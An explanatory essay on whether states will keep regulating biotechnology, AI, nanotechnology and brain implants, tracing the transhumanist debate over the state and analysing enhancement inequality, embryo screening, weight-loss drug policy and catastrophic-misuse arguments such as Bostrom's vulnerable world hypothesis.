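# Will the State Keep Governing Powerful Technologies? Biotechnology, AI, Nanotechnology and Brain-Computer Interfaces in the Long Run

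## The question, and how the dispute began

Governments now decide which medicines doctors may prescribe, which brain implants surgeons may fit and who may keep samples of dangerous viruses. Writers on the future of technology have argued since the late 1980s about whether this will last. The dispute covers biotechnology, artificial intelligence (AI), nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. One side holds that politics will continue to shape these technologies however powerful they become, because people will fight over unequal access, fear catastrophic misuse and want legal protection, and because states compete. The other side expects decentralised adoption, in which many individuals and small groups take up the technologies without permission from any central authority, until regulation is either unenforceable or unnecessary.

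Both sides often argue that some outcome is inevitable, whatever people now prefer. Such claims about the distant future are easy to make and hard to check. Evaluating them mostly means asking what exactly would cause the outcome and whether any such cause is visible now.

### The state and the four technologies

A state is the organisation that successfully claims the right to make binding rules for a territory and to impose them by force. This definition, which derives from the sociologist Max Weber, is deliberately minimal, so a state need not be democratic or large, or run any hospitals. The most important word is "successfully", because an organisation whose rules everyone ignores has stopped being a state. States also differ in state capacity, their practical ability to collect taxes, gather information and enforce their decisions.

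Biotechnology alters living things or uses their parts. As of late 2026, doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by editing the genes in a patient's blood cells, and research laboratories can order custom DNA from a supplier. Enhancement, a technical change that raises a healthy person's abilities or lifespan, is mostly still in the future. Nobody knows how to make an adult cleverer through gene editing or how to halt ageing.

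AI is software that does work that used to require human thought. Current systems write programs, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some developers keep their systems on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

Nanotechnology in the everyday sense is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and it is already used in computer chips, coatings and the fatty particles that carry some vaccines into cells. The dispute is mostly about molecular nanotechnology, which remains a proposal to build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly, possibly with machines that can copy themselves.

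A brain-computer interface is a device that links the brain to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The state's role here is easy to see. In March 2026 China's medical regulator cleared the NEO implant for people paralyzed by spinal cord injuries. It was the first invasive interface that any national regulator had approved for use beyond trials, according to Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026). China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that by July a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved implant. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has not got as far. It announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can support a request to sell a device, but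 the implant is still investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The devices' abilities are remarkable for the patients but modest by the standards of this dispute. One of seven people in a British Neuralink study, a medical student who lost the use of his limbs in a diving accident, can now operate a computer and a phone by thought, according to UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026).

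The dispute, though, is about technologies that are "arbitrarily powerful", meaning that whatever level of ability we pick, we suppose the technology exceeds it. Under that assumption, regulators can no longer rely on present-day obstacles to limit what people do. A brain implant now needs a manufacturer, a hospital and a neurosurgeon. Each is a control point, a stage in making or using a technology that involves few enough people for an authority to watch or block it. If a cheap machine at home could do the operation, those control points would be gone. But the police, the tax office and the army would have much better machines too, and it is not obvious in advance which effect would be greater. A state has a durable role in a technology if it still makes and enforces rules that change how people use the technology, even after it has become far more powerful.

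### Four claims that people run together

"The state will still matter" can mean at least four things:

1. Politics will in fact shape these technologies.
2. Only a state can do certain jobs that the technologies create.
3. The state will be able to do those jobs.
4. The state will survive in a form that people today would recognise.

The prediction about politics is by far the easiest to defend, because so little would make it true. A subsidy, a lobbying war or a failed ban would be enough. American Prohibition did not stop people drinking, but it changed who sold alcohol, what it cost and how safe it was. Showing that people will fight politically over gene editing proves only this prediction.

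A job may need a state even if no state can do it. If preventing a home-made plague requires a state, and no state is able to do it, then nobody will prevent it. Showing that only governments could handle a problem doesn't rule out this outcome, which is the worst combination. A state may also be able to do a job that doesn't need one, such as testing implants for safety when private governance, meaning rules made and enforced through firms, insurers, auditors, clubs or contracts, would have worked as well.

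Whether today's states survive is a separate question from whether they control powerful technologies. Control could pass to a single world authority or to companies that own territory, and there would still be politics and someone enforcing rules. Or today's states could last for centuries, running courts and collecting taxes, without any control over what people do with their own genomes.

A lasting role for the state depends on the state existing and being able to act. It can have that role even if the job doesn't strictly need a state, since many states do things that others could do.

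Whether the state should control these technologies is a separate question from whether it will. A person can expect state control while dreading it, or want it badly while thinking it hopeless. In practice, people's wishes influence their forecasts on both sides. Opponents of the state go from thinking it should not interfere to thinking it won't be able to, and its defenders go from thinking somebody must stop a technology to thinking somebody will.

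### The Extropians

The dispute took its modern shape among transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. They broadly agreed about where technology was heading but disagreed about the role of the state.

The idea that machines would outgrow governments is a little older than the transhumanist movement in its current form. Bell and Taillandier recount in *Cosmos-Politanism* that transhumanist thinkers between the world wars were mostly British socialists who hoped for planning on a world scale, while the Iranian-American futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, writing from about 1970, expected computer networks to make national governments and international organisations obsolete. The libertarian version began in 1988, when Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student in California who later renamed himself Max More, started the magazine *Extropy*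 with a fellow student, Tom W. Bell. They used the title word to mean the opposite of entropy. A mailing list followed in 1991, then an Extropy Institute, and in 1994 a first conference, where the speakers included Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology.

More drew up a set of Extropian Principles, which had settled at five by the early 1990s. The fifth was "spontaneous order", and the sociologist James Hughes (2002) quotes it in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*: "Supporting decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes." The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices, languages and customs have a usable order that no one designed. That order arises because millions of people adjust to one another, and a central planner could not gather the knowledge those adjustments contain. The Extropians took this much further than Hayek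 did. In 1991 the magazine ran an essay by Bell on "privately produced law" and one by More called "Order Without Orderers". Some on the mailing list would have kept a minimal state for policing and money, but Bell and Taillandier find that most wanted to privatise even police and national defence, with contracts to secure property.

The Extropians' views on how the state would lose its power did not fit together very well. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, reports that they thought the state would become irrelevant, but also that they blamed government regulation for the slow progress of medicine. A state that can slow down medicine is not yet irrelevant, so something would have to change. Part of their answer was exit, which meant escaping a rule by moving oneself, one's business or one's data to another jurisdiction. Bell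 proposed a settlement on the high seas, while More looked to space and conceded that Earth itself would probably stay "statist". With that concession, he was no longer predicting that the state would disappear, only that some people would get out of its reach.

More then softened the principle. The change is often dated to 2000, following Hughes, but More (1998) had already mentioned "replacing Spontaneous Order with Open Society" in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, a message to the mailing list on 21 October that year. In the full text, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) favoured the rule of law and judged law and government by how well they served happiness and progress. He still deeply distrusted "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts", and he accepted strict communities only if members were free to leave. But the old principle had come close to ruling out the state by definition,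 whereas under the new one an Extropian could in theory decide from the evidence that a particular regulation was worth having.

Most members seem to have remained libertarian. In a poll of the mailing list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or "anarchist/self-governance". A footnote in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, another version of Hughes's 2002 essay, gives the remainder: 18% were liberal or left in the American sense, 5% conservative or moderate, 7% apolitical and 15% "other", most of whom Hughes describes as favouring a minimal state. Hughes does not give the number of responses, and people who answer such polls are rarely a fair sample even of the list. Over 80% of respondents were male and more than half were under thirty. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, which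 may help explain why fifteen years of patient work on legislation did not appeal to them.

Even so, in 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian, announced a political action committee, the Progress Action Coalition, to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against people who wanted to ban them. There would be little point in lobbying a state that was about to become irrelevant.

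### The World Transhumanist Association and Hughes's six reasons

European transhumanists had meanwhile tired of the Californian line. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, in 1997 according to Hughes or 1998 according to Bell and Taillandier, to make room for a wider range of political views. Extropians including More helped write its founding Declaration, but it reads quite differently from the Principles. The Declaration warns that advanced technology could end intelligent life, calls for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented", and declines to back any party.

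The association polled its members in 2003 and 2005, and Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, published the results. Grouping the answers gives a rough comparison with the Extropian list:

| Self-description | Extropian list, 2002 | Association, 2003 | Association, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian or similar | 56% | 23% | 22% |
| Liberal, green, socialist or other left | 18% | 35% | 38% |
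| Moderate or conservative | 5% | 11% | 10% |
| Other | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Not political | 7% | 15% | 12% |

The categories do not match exactly (the association counted left-wing anarchists with the socialists, for instance), but that difference cannot explain so wide a gap in the top row. Hughes later wrote that the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in the association's surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. The ratios were nearer to 1.3 to one in 2003 and 1.6 to one in 2005.

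Much of the story of this dispute comes from Hughes, who was a party to it, so his account needs some care. He had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980 and became the association's executive director. In January 2002 he circulated an early version of his history, which described the movement as born from affluent, male, American libertarianism. Vita-More (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, told him this was wrong and that the movement came from an international group with varied politics. Another reply, *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), was closer to his view. It granted that spontaneous order sounds unthreatening but argued that it implies a social order different from the present one. Bell and Taillandier, historians of political thought with no stake in the matter, confirm the main division, in which More's wing rejected the state and Bostrom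 wanted states to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

Bostrom's position also shows that someone can firmly believe in the need for enforced rules without expecting today's states to enforce them, so the survival of the state needs separate treatment. He argued that preventing human extinction could override national sovereignty, and he wrote about a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, which might or might not be a world state.

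*Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) makes the fullest case for the state from inside the movement. Hughes evidently revised the essay later, since it describes a 2003 conference. He gave six reasons why even enthusiasts need a state. Five are tasks for the state: guarding against catastrophes, reassuring a public that would otherwise demand bans, keeping enhancement from widening inequality, restraining monopolies and overbroad patents, and protecting enhanced people from persecution. The sixth is that a movement that wants to replace chance with design should not revere the market for being unplanned.

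These are mostly arguments that a job needs a state. Hughes says much less about whether a state could enforce its rules on people determined to evade them. His main example of a government trying to control what people put into their own bodies is the American war on drugs, which he concludes made the problem worse. The Extropians focused on how people might escape the state and said little about who would do its work afterwards. Both sides could have been right, which would have been bad for everyone, because people would be able to escape a state whose work was still needed. They hardly differed on whether the technologies would be adopted. Hughes thought that they "will most likely not be stopped", and took this as a reason for democrats to bargain over the terms.

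The alliance between the wings did not last. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009. According to Hughes, who was on the losing side, libertarians took over its board that year, pushed out the left, and later consolidated their position with money from the investor Peter Thiel.

By then the argument was moving to AI, where it now divides much larger and richer groups in the same way. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, describes the "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI that matches people at every mental task, with no oversight or regulation, and who deny that it poses a serious threat. Their opponents fear that such a system could destroy humanity. Many of these opponents draw on Bostrom, whose work Bell and Taillandier connect with more than $300 million of spending on AI safety since 2015. Thomas, a critic of both camps, attributes the accelerationists'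 confidence to "emotional revulsion" at the prospect of government intervention. That may be so, but it wouldn't make them wrong, and whether governments could control such systems has to be settled on other grounds.

Thomas also traces the Extropian dream of exit into neoreaction, a movement whose writers want to break nation states up into many privately owned territories, each run by a chief executive or a monarch. Someone in each territory would still make binding rules and impose them by force, so each would be a small state by Weber's definition and far from spontaneous order.

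## Unequal access to enhancement

Inequality is one of Hughes's six reasons for keeping a state, and the one closest to a prediction. He wrote in 2002 that biotechnology would let the wealthy have "healthier, stronger, more intelligent and longer-lived children", and that the public would resist it unless everyone could have it too. He proposed that national health insurance cover genetic choice and enhancement. He also expected AI and nanotechnology to widen inequality by taking over people's work, and he wanted a shorter working week and a guaranteed income so that the unemployed would not go back to smashing machines.

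The argument has changed little since. Hughes's *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009) still looked to regulation and universal health care to satisfy critics on the left. Al-Rodhan's *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality* (2025) extends the worry to relations between countries and warns of "castes of enhanced and unenhanced".

These writers mostly say what governments ought to do. Forecasting what governments will do also requires an account of the causes. A new enhancement is expensive at first, so the rich buy it. Their children become more capable, earn more, and can buy the next enhancement for their own children. The people left out demand a ban or public provision, and politicians respond because these people outnumber the buyers.

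Any of these steps could fail. The enhancement might become cheap before anyone gains much from it, or it might not work well enough to matter. The people left out might not care, or have no way to make politicians listen.

### A game for two people

Suppose two people each decide whether to buy an enhancement that costs c. A buyer receives an absolute gain a, such as extra years of good health, whatever the other person does. If only one of them buys, the buyer also receives a positional advantage g, a benefit that comes only from being ahead, such as getting the better job, and the other person loses g. The table shows one person's result when g is 5 and c is 4, first for a small absolute gain and then for a larger one.

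| Your choice | The other person does not enhance | The other person enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enhance | 0 | −g = −5 |
| Enhance, with a = 2 | a + g − c = 3 | a − c = −2 |
| Enhance, with a = 6 | a + g − c = 7 | a − c = 2 |

With a = 2, each person does better by buying, whatever the other does. If the other person holds back, buying brings 3 instead of 0. If the other person buys, buying too cuts the loss from 5 to 2. So both buy, their advantages over each other cancel out, and both end at −2 instead of 0. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each person add up to a result that nobody wanted. It arises whenever the cost is more than a but less than a + g. Both people would be better off under an enforced rule against buying, so both have a reason to vote for one.

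With a = 6, both buy again, but now they end at +2, so a ban would hurt them both. The only remaining dispute is over who can afford the enhancement.

Agreeing on a policy is harder when one of the two people starts out richer and only that person can afford the enhancement. With a = 2, the richer person ends at 3 and the poorer at −5, so a ban that returned both to 0 would no longer have everyone's support. With a = 6, the richer person gets 7 as the only buyer, but just 2 once the poorer person also has the enhancement. The rich therefore have a reason to oppose public provision even if it costs them nothing in tax.

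Which version applies depends on the enhancement. Avoiding Alzheimer's disease is mostly an absolute gain, while being taller than average is mostly positional. Intelligence is probably both, which may be why people disagree about it so much.

### Two routes from inequality to policy

A loss to the people left out does not produce a policy by itself. Political economists have two well-known accounts of how it might.

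Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) describes a model in which everyone pays the same share of income in tax and the government divides the money equally. Anyone with a below-average income therefore gets back more than they pay. A few very high incomes pull the average above the income of the median voter, who is in the middle of the income ranking, so the median voter gains from some redistribution.

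If five people have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 140, the average is 50 and the median is 30. Under a 10% tax whose revenue is shared equally, the median voter pays 3 and receives 5. If an enhancement raises the top income to 240, the average rises to 70, and the median voter receives 7 for the same 3. In the full model, the tax is higher the further the average is above the median, but taxes also discourage work, so the median voter stops raising them when the lost output costs as much as the extra transfer brings.

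The model assumes that majorities decide, that every vote counts equally and that people vote according to their own income. It also assumes that the state can collect the tax from people who would rather move their money elsewhere. Democracies meet these conditions to varying degrees, and tests across countries have given mixed results. Sweden redistributes more than the United States although its incomes before tax are more equal, the reverse of what the model predicts.

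The model also implies that support for public provision of enhancement may fall once most people have bought it. While only a minority has it, the median voter is among those left out and may well vote for public provision. Once 60% of people have bought it, the median voter is probably one of the buyers and would lose an advantage if the other 40% caught up.

The other route doesn't need elections. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a rich elite that governs and a poor majority that becomes organised enough to revolt only in occasional crises. The elite would rather pay than lose everything, so it promises transfers. But the poor know that the elite can stop paying once the crisis passes.

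Suppose a revolt would bring the poor goods worth 30 over ten years, the elite can hand over at most 10 in any one year, and the poor can threaten to revolt in only one of the ten years. They expect 10 from the elite that year and nothing afterward, so they revolt. An offer of 4 a year, worth 40 in total, would satisfy them if they could rely on it, but only an institution that outlasts the crisis makes it reliable. The most important such institution is the vote, because it gives the poor a say over policy even in years when they can't threaten revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why European elites in the nineteenth century extended the vote instead of just making concessions.

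By this reasoning, a promise from today's buyers of enhancements to share them with everyone later is worth little, since the buyers' descendants may be much harder to threaten by then. A legal entitlement would be worth more, provided that people without enhancements could still vote to defend it. This route assumes that the people left out can organise, that a revolt would hurt the elite, that repression would be worse for the elite than concessions, and that institutions are harder to reverse than promises. Very powerful technology could weaken several of these assumptions at once, for instance if the elite no longer needed other people's work.

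Neither model implies that the state would respond by handing out enhancements. The median voter might prefer cash. A ban might look cheaper still because it needs no new tax, though the state would have to pay to enforce it.

### Whether waiting helps

The standard libertarian reply is that prices fall, so people who can't afford an enhancement at first only have to wait. The first people to buy mobile phones paid a great deal for poor ones, and their money helped to develop the phones that nearly everyone has now.

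Hughes accepts part of this. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of his book *Citizen Cyborg*, quotes him as saying that early enhancement of the rich is "probably still good for the rest of us in the long term", because it leads to "cheaper, higher-quality technology". The reviewer, a libertarian, thinks Hughes should have gone further and complains that he proposes redistributing wealth without asking how people create it. Hughes's concession is still a large one, because if prices fall fast enough, the anger that is supposed to lead the state to intervene may never build up.

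Waiting for prices to fall works reasonably well for drugs, but not for genes that parents choose before birth. Someone who cannot afford a memory pill until forty instead of thirty loses ten years of benefit. If embryo editing became cheap in 2050, it would be too late for someone born in 2040, who would spend a lifetime competing with people whose parents could pay for it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015) that falling prices may not close the gap, even for people who buy later. With cameras and computers, the price of any given feature falls, but the price of the best model stays about the same. Most people replace their devices every few years, but many enhancements would not allow this. A child born from a selected embryo cannot benefit from later improvements in embryo selection. Brain implants may also be hard to replace. Deaf children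 do best with cochlear implants when surgeons fit them very early, and if other implants also need a young brain to adapt to them, adults will be unable to switch to a later model. Surgery can also scar or remove tissue that a better device would need.

Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race". He supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so the best ones look clunky within five years. People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years near the peak of their abilities relative to others. In his scenario, that period would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, before younger people with newer enhancements overtook them.

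This can turn a gain into a loss even in the version of the game where both people benefit. Two people with a = 6 end at +2, but if a later generation has a better enhancement and each of the two loses another 5, they finish at −3, whether they bought theirs to get ahead or to be healthy. Sparrow concludes that it can be rational to buy such an enhancement when it is on sale and also to wish that nobody could buy it, and that voters might therefore prohibit enhancements that cannot be updated. He expects large majorities to support regulation in such cases. That seems too hopeful while the rich still gain from being ahead, although they too could lose out to the next generation.

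He also doubts Hughes's remedy, because the state would have to update the whole population every few years, at enormous cost, to keep everyone close to the best available enhancements. This is a good objection to public provision of implants and drugs, but a weaker one for embryo enhancement, which can't be applied to people already born. The state would only have to offer each year's parents the best method available that year. This would close the gap between rich and poor children of the same age, but older people would still fall behind younger ones.

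A lot depends on how fast enhancements improve. Sparrow grants that if improvements took decades, as they have in psychiatry, becoming outdated would feel much like ordinary ageing. Older people might also gain from the wealth and inventions of better-enhanced younger people. But he is sceptical that the benefits would spread far. He points out that wealthy Californians already live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa and do little about it. The comparison is also a problem for the inequality argument. It is hard to think of a more serious inequality than a gap of decades in lifespan, yet it has not led California to provide health care for Africans, who cannot vote there.

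Sparrow argues that societies can stop a technology even if it gives its users a competitive edge, since they have often failed to develop things they knew how to make. He adds that people who call a technology inevitable often also want government money for it. Surgeons, physicians and pharmacists need licences, and a government could forbid them to supply particular enhancements. This is a good answer as long as people need these professionals to get enhancements.

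### Whether people want the state to act

Inequality leads to policy only if people expect it, mind it and want the government to address it. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) covers all three, though its survey of 10,260 American adults dates from November 2021. Asked about widespread use of gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, 55% expected it to widen the gap between Americans with higher and lower incomes, 35% expected little difference and 8% expected the gap to narrow. UPI (2016) reported that in a Pew survey from March 2016, 73% similarly thought that brain chips would increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first.

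Many respondents also expected something like the trap in the game. Only 48% wanted the gene editing for their own baby, but 73% thought most parents would feel pressure to get it if it became widespread. The contrast was sharper for brain chips that speed up thinking. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about possibilities ahead for human enhancement* found that 78% did not want one, yet 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one.

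A majority of Americans expected more inequality, but their demand for government action was much less clear. If gene editing of babies became widespread, 51% would worry more that government would not go far enough in regulating it, and 47% that it would go too far. The split mostly followed party lines, with 63% of Democrats more worried about too little regulation and 62% of Republicans about too much. Only 41% wanted federal agencies to play a major role in setting standards, while 67% wanted medical scientists to do so.

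Objections to enhancement can also be religious. Among highly religious Americans, 46% called the gene editing a bad idea for society and 14% a good one, while among the least religious 20% called it bad and 43% good. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, about 55% rejected screening embryos for complex traits and about 21% accepted it. One student argued that people should not go against God's will to improve their future. A majority with such objections could ban an enhancement for reasons unrelated to who can afford it.

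Opinions on embryo screening also seem easy to change. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a comparison in which approval of screening was 28 percentage points lower among people who first read a list of possible concerns than among people who had not, and those who read the list were more often unsure. The list included unequal access because of high cost, but also low accuracy, the discarding of embryos and several other concerns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to inequality.

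*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that gives some indication of what public provision would achieve. In October 2023, 1,438 adults responded, 57% of those invited. Separate groups answered questions about embryo screening, gene editing and exam preparation courses. Respondents had to imagine that the service was free, that 10% of people already used it, and that it would raise their child's chance of entering a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. The average stated likelihood of using it was 57% for screening and 48% for editing, compared with 43% and 34% in an earlier American survey. These figures are high for a gain of two percentage points in the chance of a place at a top university, which is a highly positional good.

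Richer Singaporeans were more willing to use enhancement even when the price was set at zero. In households with incomes of at least 10,000 Singapore dollars a month, the average likelihood of using screening was 65%, against 54% in poorer households. For editing, it was 57% against 45%. Hughes's national health insurance would remove the price, but on these figures the rich would still use enhancement more.

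People may also use embryo testing more than they say they would. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports an August 2026 study, led by Edmond Awad, of 1,467 American adults. Of the 735 asked about testing, 79% were willing to test embryos for heart disease and 65% for low IQ. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one. A raised chance of heart disease made them 40 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, compared with 32 points for low IQ and only 19 for vision impairment, a medical condition. The pattern was similar among 623 adults in China.

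All these choices were hypothetical, and the scenarios made the predictions look far more reliable than they are. Still, the study suggests that a rule allowing tests for disease but not for traits would go against what many parents want once they see the data.

### Embryo screening

Embryo screening is the closest service now on sale to the enhancement described in the argument. A clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo. A company reads the DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to produce polygenic scores, which estimate the child's chance of a disease or its likely height or IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

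Costs are clearly high, as the first step of the argument claims. Orchid Health, which screens only for disease, charges $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for five. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) puts the top price in the industry at $50,000, excluding in vitro fertilisation (IVF). One IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover it (opinion article in Live Science, 2026).

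The number of users is still tiny. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born as a result. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year.

How much these children gain is in dispute. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus Genomics offers to screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts traits, including intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, its rival Herasight claimed that using its own predictor could add 6 to 9 IQ points and called Nucleus's predictions unreliable. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the whole method too immature to give reliable estimates. If the college is right,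 rich parents are so far buying their children little or no advantage.

Governments have reacted very differently to the same product. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts Germany's legal caution with Israel's enthusiasm for the technology and the American preference for leaving it to the market. Singapore does not permit it. The restrictive countries wrote their rules before any class of genetically selected children existed, so existing inequality cannot explain those rules, though fear of future inequality may have played some part. In the United States, where the rich are buying the technology, there is so far neither a federal ban nor public provision. A ban in one country can also make access more unequal because, as Haining and colleagues warn, the affluent can travel to a clinic abroad.

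### Weight-loss drugs

The political half of the argument is easier to test with GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite and cause large weight losses. Millions of people want them, they clearly work, and at first many could not afford them. They treat a disease, so they are not strictly enhancements, and voters should be more willing to pay for them than for extra IQ points. If unequal access to these drugs did not lead the state to intervene, unequal access to enhancements would be unlikely to.

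The US government has widened access to weight-loss drugs, but slowly and only partly. When the GLP-1 drug Wegovy went on sale in the United States in 2021, its list price was about $1,350 a month, and a 2003 law barred Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from paying for weight-loss drugs. In 2024 Medicare allowed coverage for overweight patients with heart disease, after a trial found that the drug prevented heart attacks and strokes. The Biden administration then proposed covering such drugs for obesity itself. The Trump administration dropped that plan in April 2025, but in November it announced a deal with the two main manufacturers under which Medicare would pay about $245 a month and patients $50, starting in mid-2026.

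Other governments held back because of the cost. California's Medicaid program stopped covering the drugs for weight loss in January 2026. England's National Health Service began offering the drug tirzepatide through family doctors in June 2025, but planned to reach only about 220,000 of the roughly 3.4 million eligible people over three years. Most British users kept buying the drugs privately.

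This case partly supports the inequality argument. Many voters could not afford the drugs, and governments did widen access. But the timing seems to have depended more on trial results, budgets and price negotiations than on anger at the rich for being thin, and no important party wanted to ban the drugs to make everyone equal. The case also supports the libertarian reply only in part. Prices did fall, partly through competition, but governments had helped keep them high by granting patents, and later helped bring them down by bargaining.

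"Inevitable" therefore applies only to a political fight, which is close to certain if an enhancement works, stays expensive and leaves out a large number of voters. The people left out may lose that fight, or may want a ban instead of public provision. The argument is strongest for an enhancement that parents must choose before birth and that stays expensive for a generation, because people who miss it cannot benefit by waiting for the price to fall. Even then, the argument explains why many people would want the state to act but assumes that the state could.

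## Catastrophic misuse

Hughes put catastrophes first among his six reasons for a state. A society may not survive a man-made plague, though it can survive the harm done by unequal access to enhancement.

Hughes concluded that only governments could protect against technological catastrophes. Libertarians often argue that insurance gives dangerous businesses a reason to be careful even without inspections, because insurers charge more for riskier work. Hughes asked, "What insurance policy covers accidental destruction of the biosphere?" He also could not see how a gene therapy firm would include the costs of bioterrorism in its accounts. He reported that thinking about such disasters had moved even Max More away from libertarianism.

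Hughes had also accused the Extropians of dismissing these dangers, which was unfair to some people on their mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, objected in a January 2002 message, also titled *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*. The list had debated how to guard against runaway self-copying machines, and Yudkowsky thought he had been the most worried person in the debate.

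### Harms too large to pay for

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Courts deal with many harmful externalities by making whoever caused the harm pay for it, but this works only if that person or organization has enough money.

Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets does work that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. For society, the expected cost (the chance multiplied by the size of the loss) is $100 million a year. The firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected cost is 1/10,000 of $100 million, or $10,000 a year. A safety measure that halved the risk for $1 million a year would save society an average of $50 million a year but save the firm only $5,000, so a firm that looked only at its own accounts would not buy it.

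Compulsory insurance can close this gap when the possible harm is smaller. Here an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year, which is everything the firm owns, so the firm would have to become much safer or shut down. That would be the right outcome, but no insurer could honour the policy. Even the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital between them. Insurance also relies on the many customers who escape a disaster to pay for the few who don't, but nobody would escape this one. A high premium also does nothing to deter someone who wants to release a disease on purpose.

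The alternative is to prevent the harm with licences, inspections and bans. A private body can write such rules, but somebody has to impose them on firms that refuse to join. This is a good argument that the job needs a state, but not that a state will do it well, since no government could pay for the destruction of the biosphere either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat for more than ten years.

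### The number of people who could do it

Catastrophes also become more likely as more people gain the ability to cause them, even if nobody becomes more reckless or hostile. If N people each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows this chance when p is one in a million.

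| People with the ability | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

A society with a thousand such people, say the staff of a few specialised laboratories, could expect to wait about a thousand years for a disaster, while one with a million could expect to wait about one year. For small p, the expected wait depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, so making each person ten times less likely to cause a disaster helps as much as making the ability ten times rarer. A government can restrict who has the ability only if there are control points. Otherwise it has to change what people do with the ability.

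### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known development of this idea, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

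- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

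He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's people dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His main example is nuclear weapons. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Physicists did not know this in advance, and Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have built a bomb from household materials. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated the materials. But the secret would have come out anyway, and among millions of people with the means to destroy a city, hundreds would probably have done it. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

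| Type | Route to devastation | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people who are cooperating well use it by mistake | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone exercises it |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy, and a few people want it | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
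| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Much worse global warming | Global governance |

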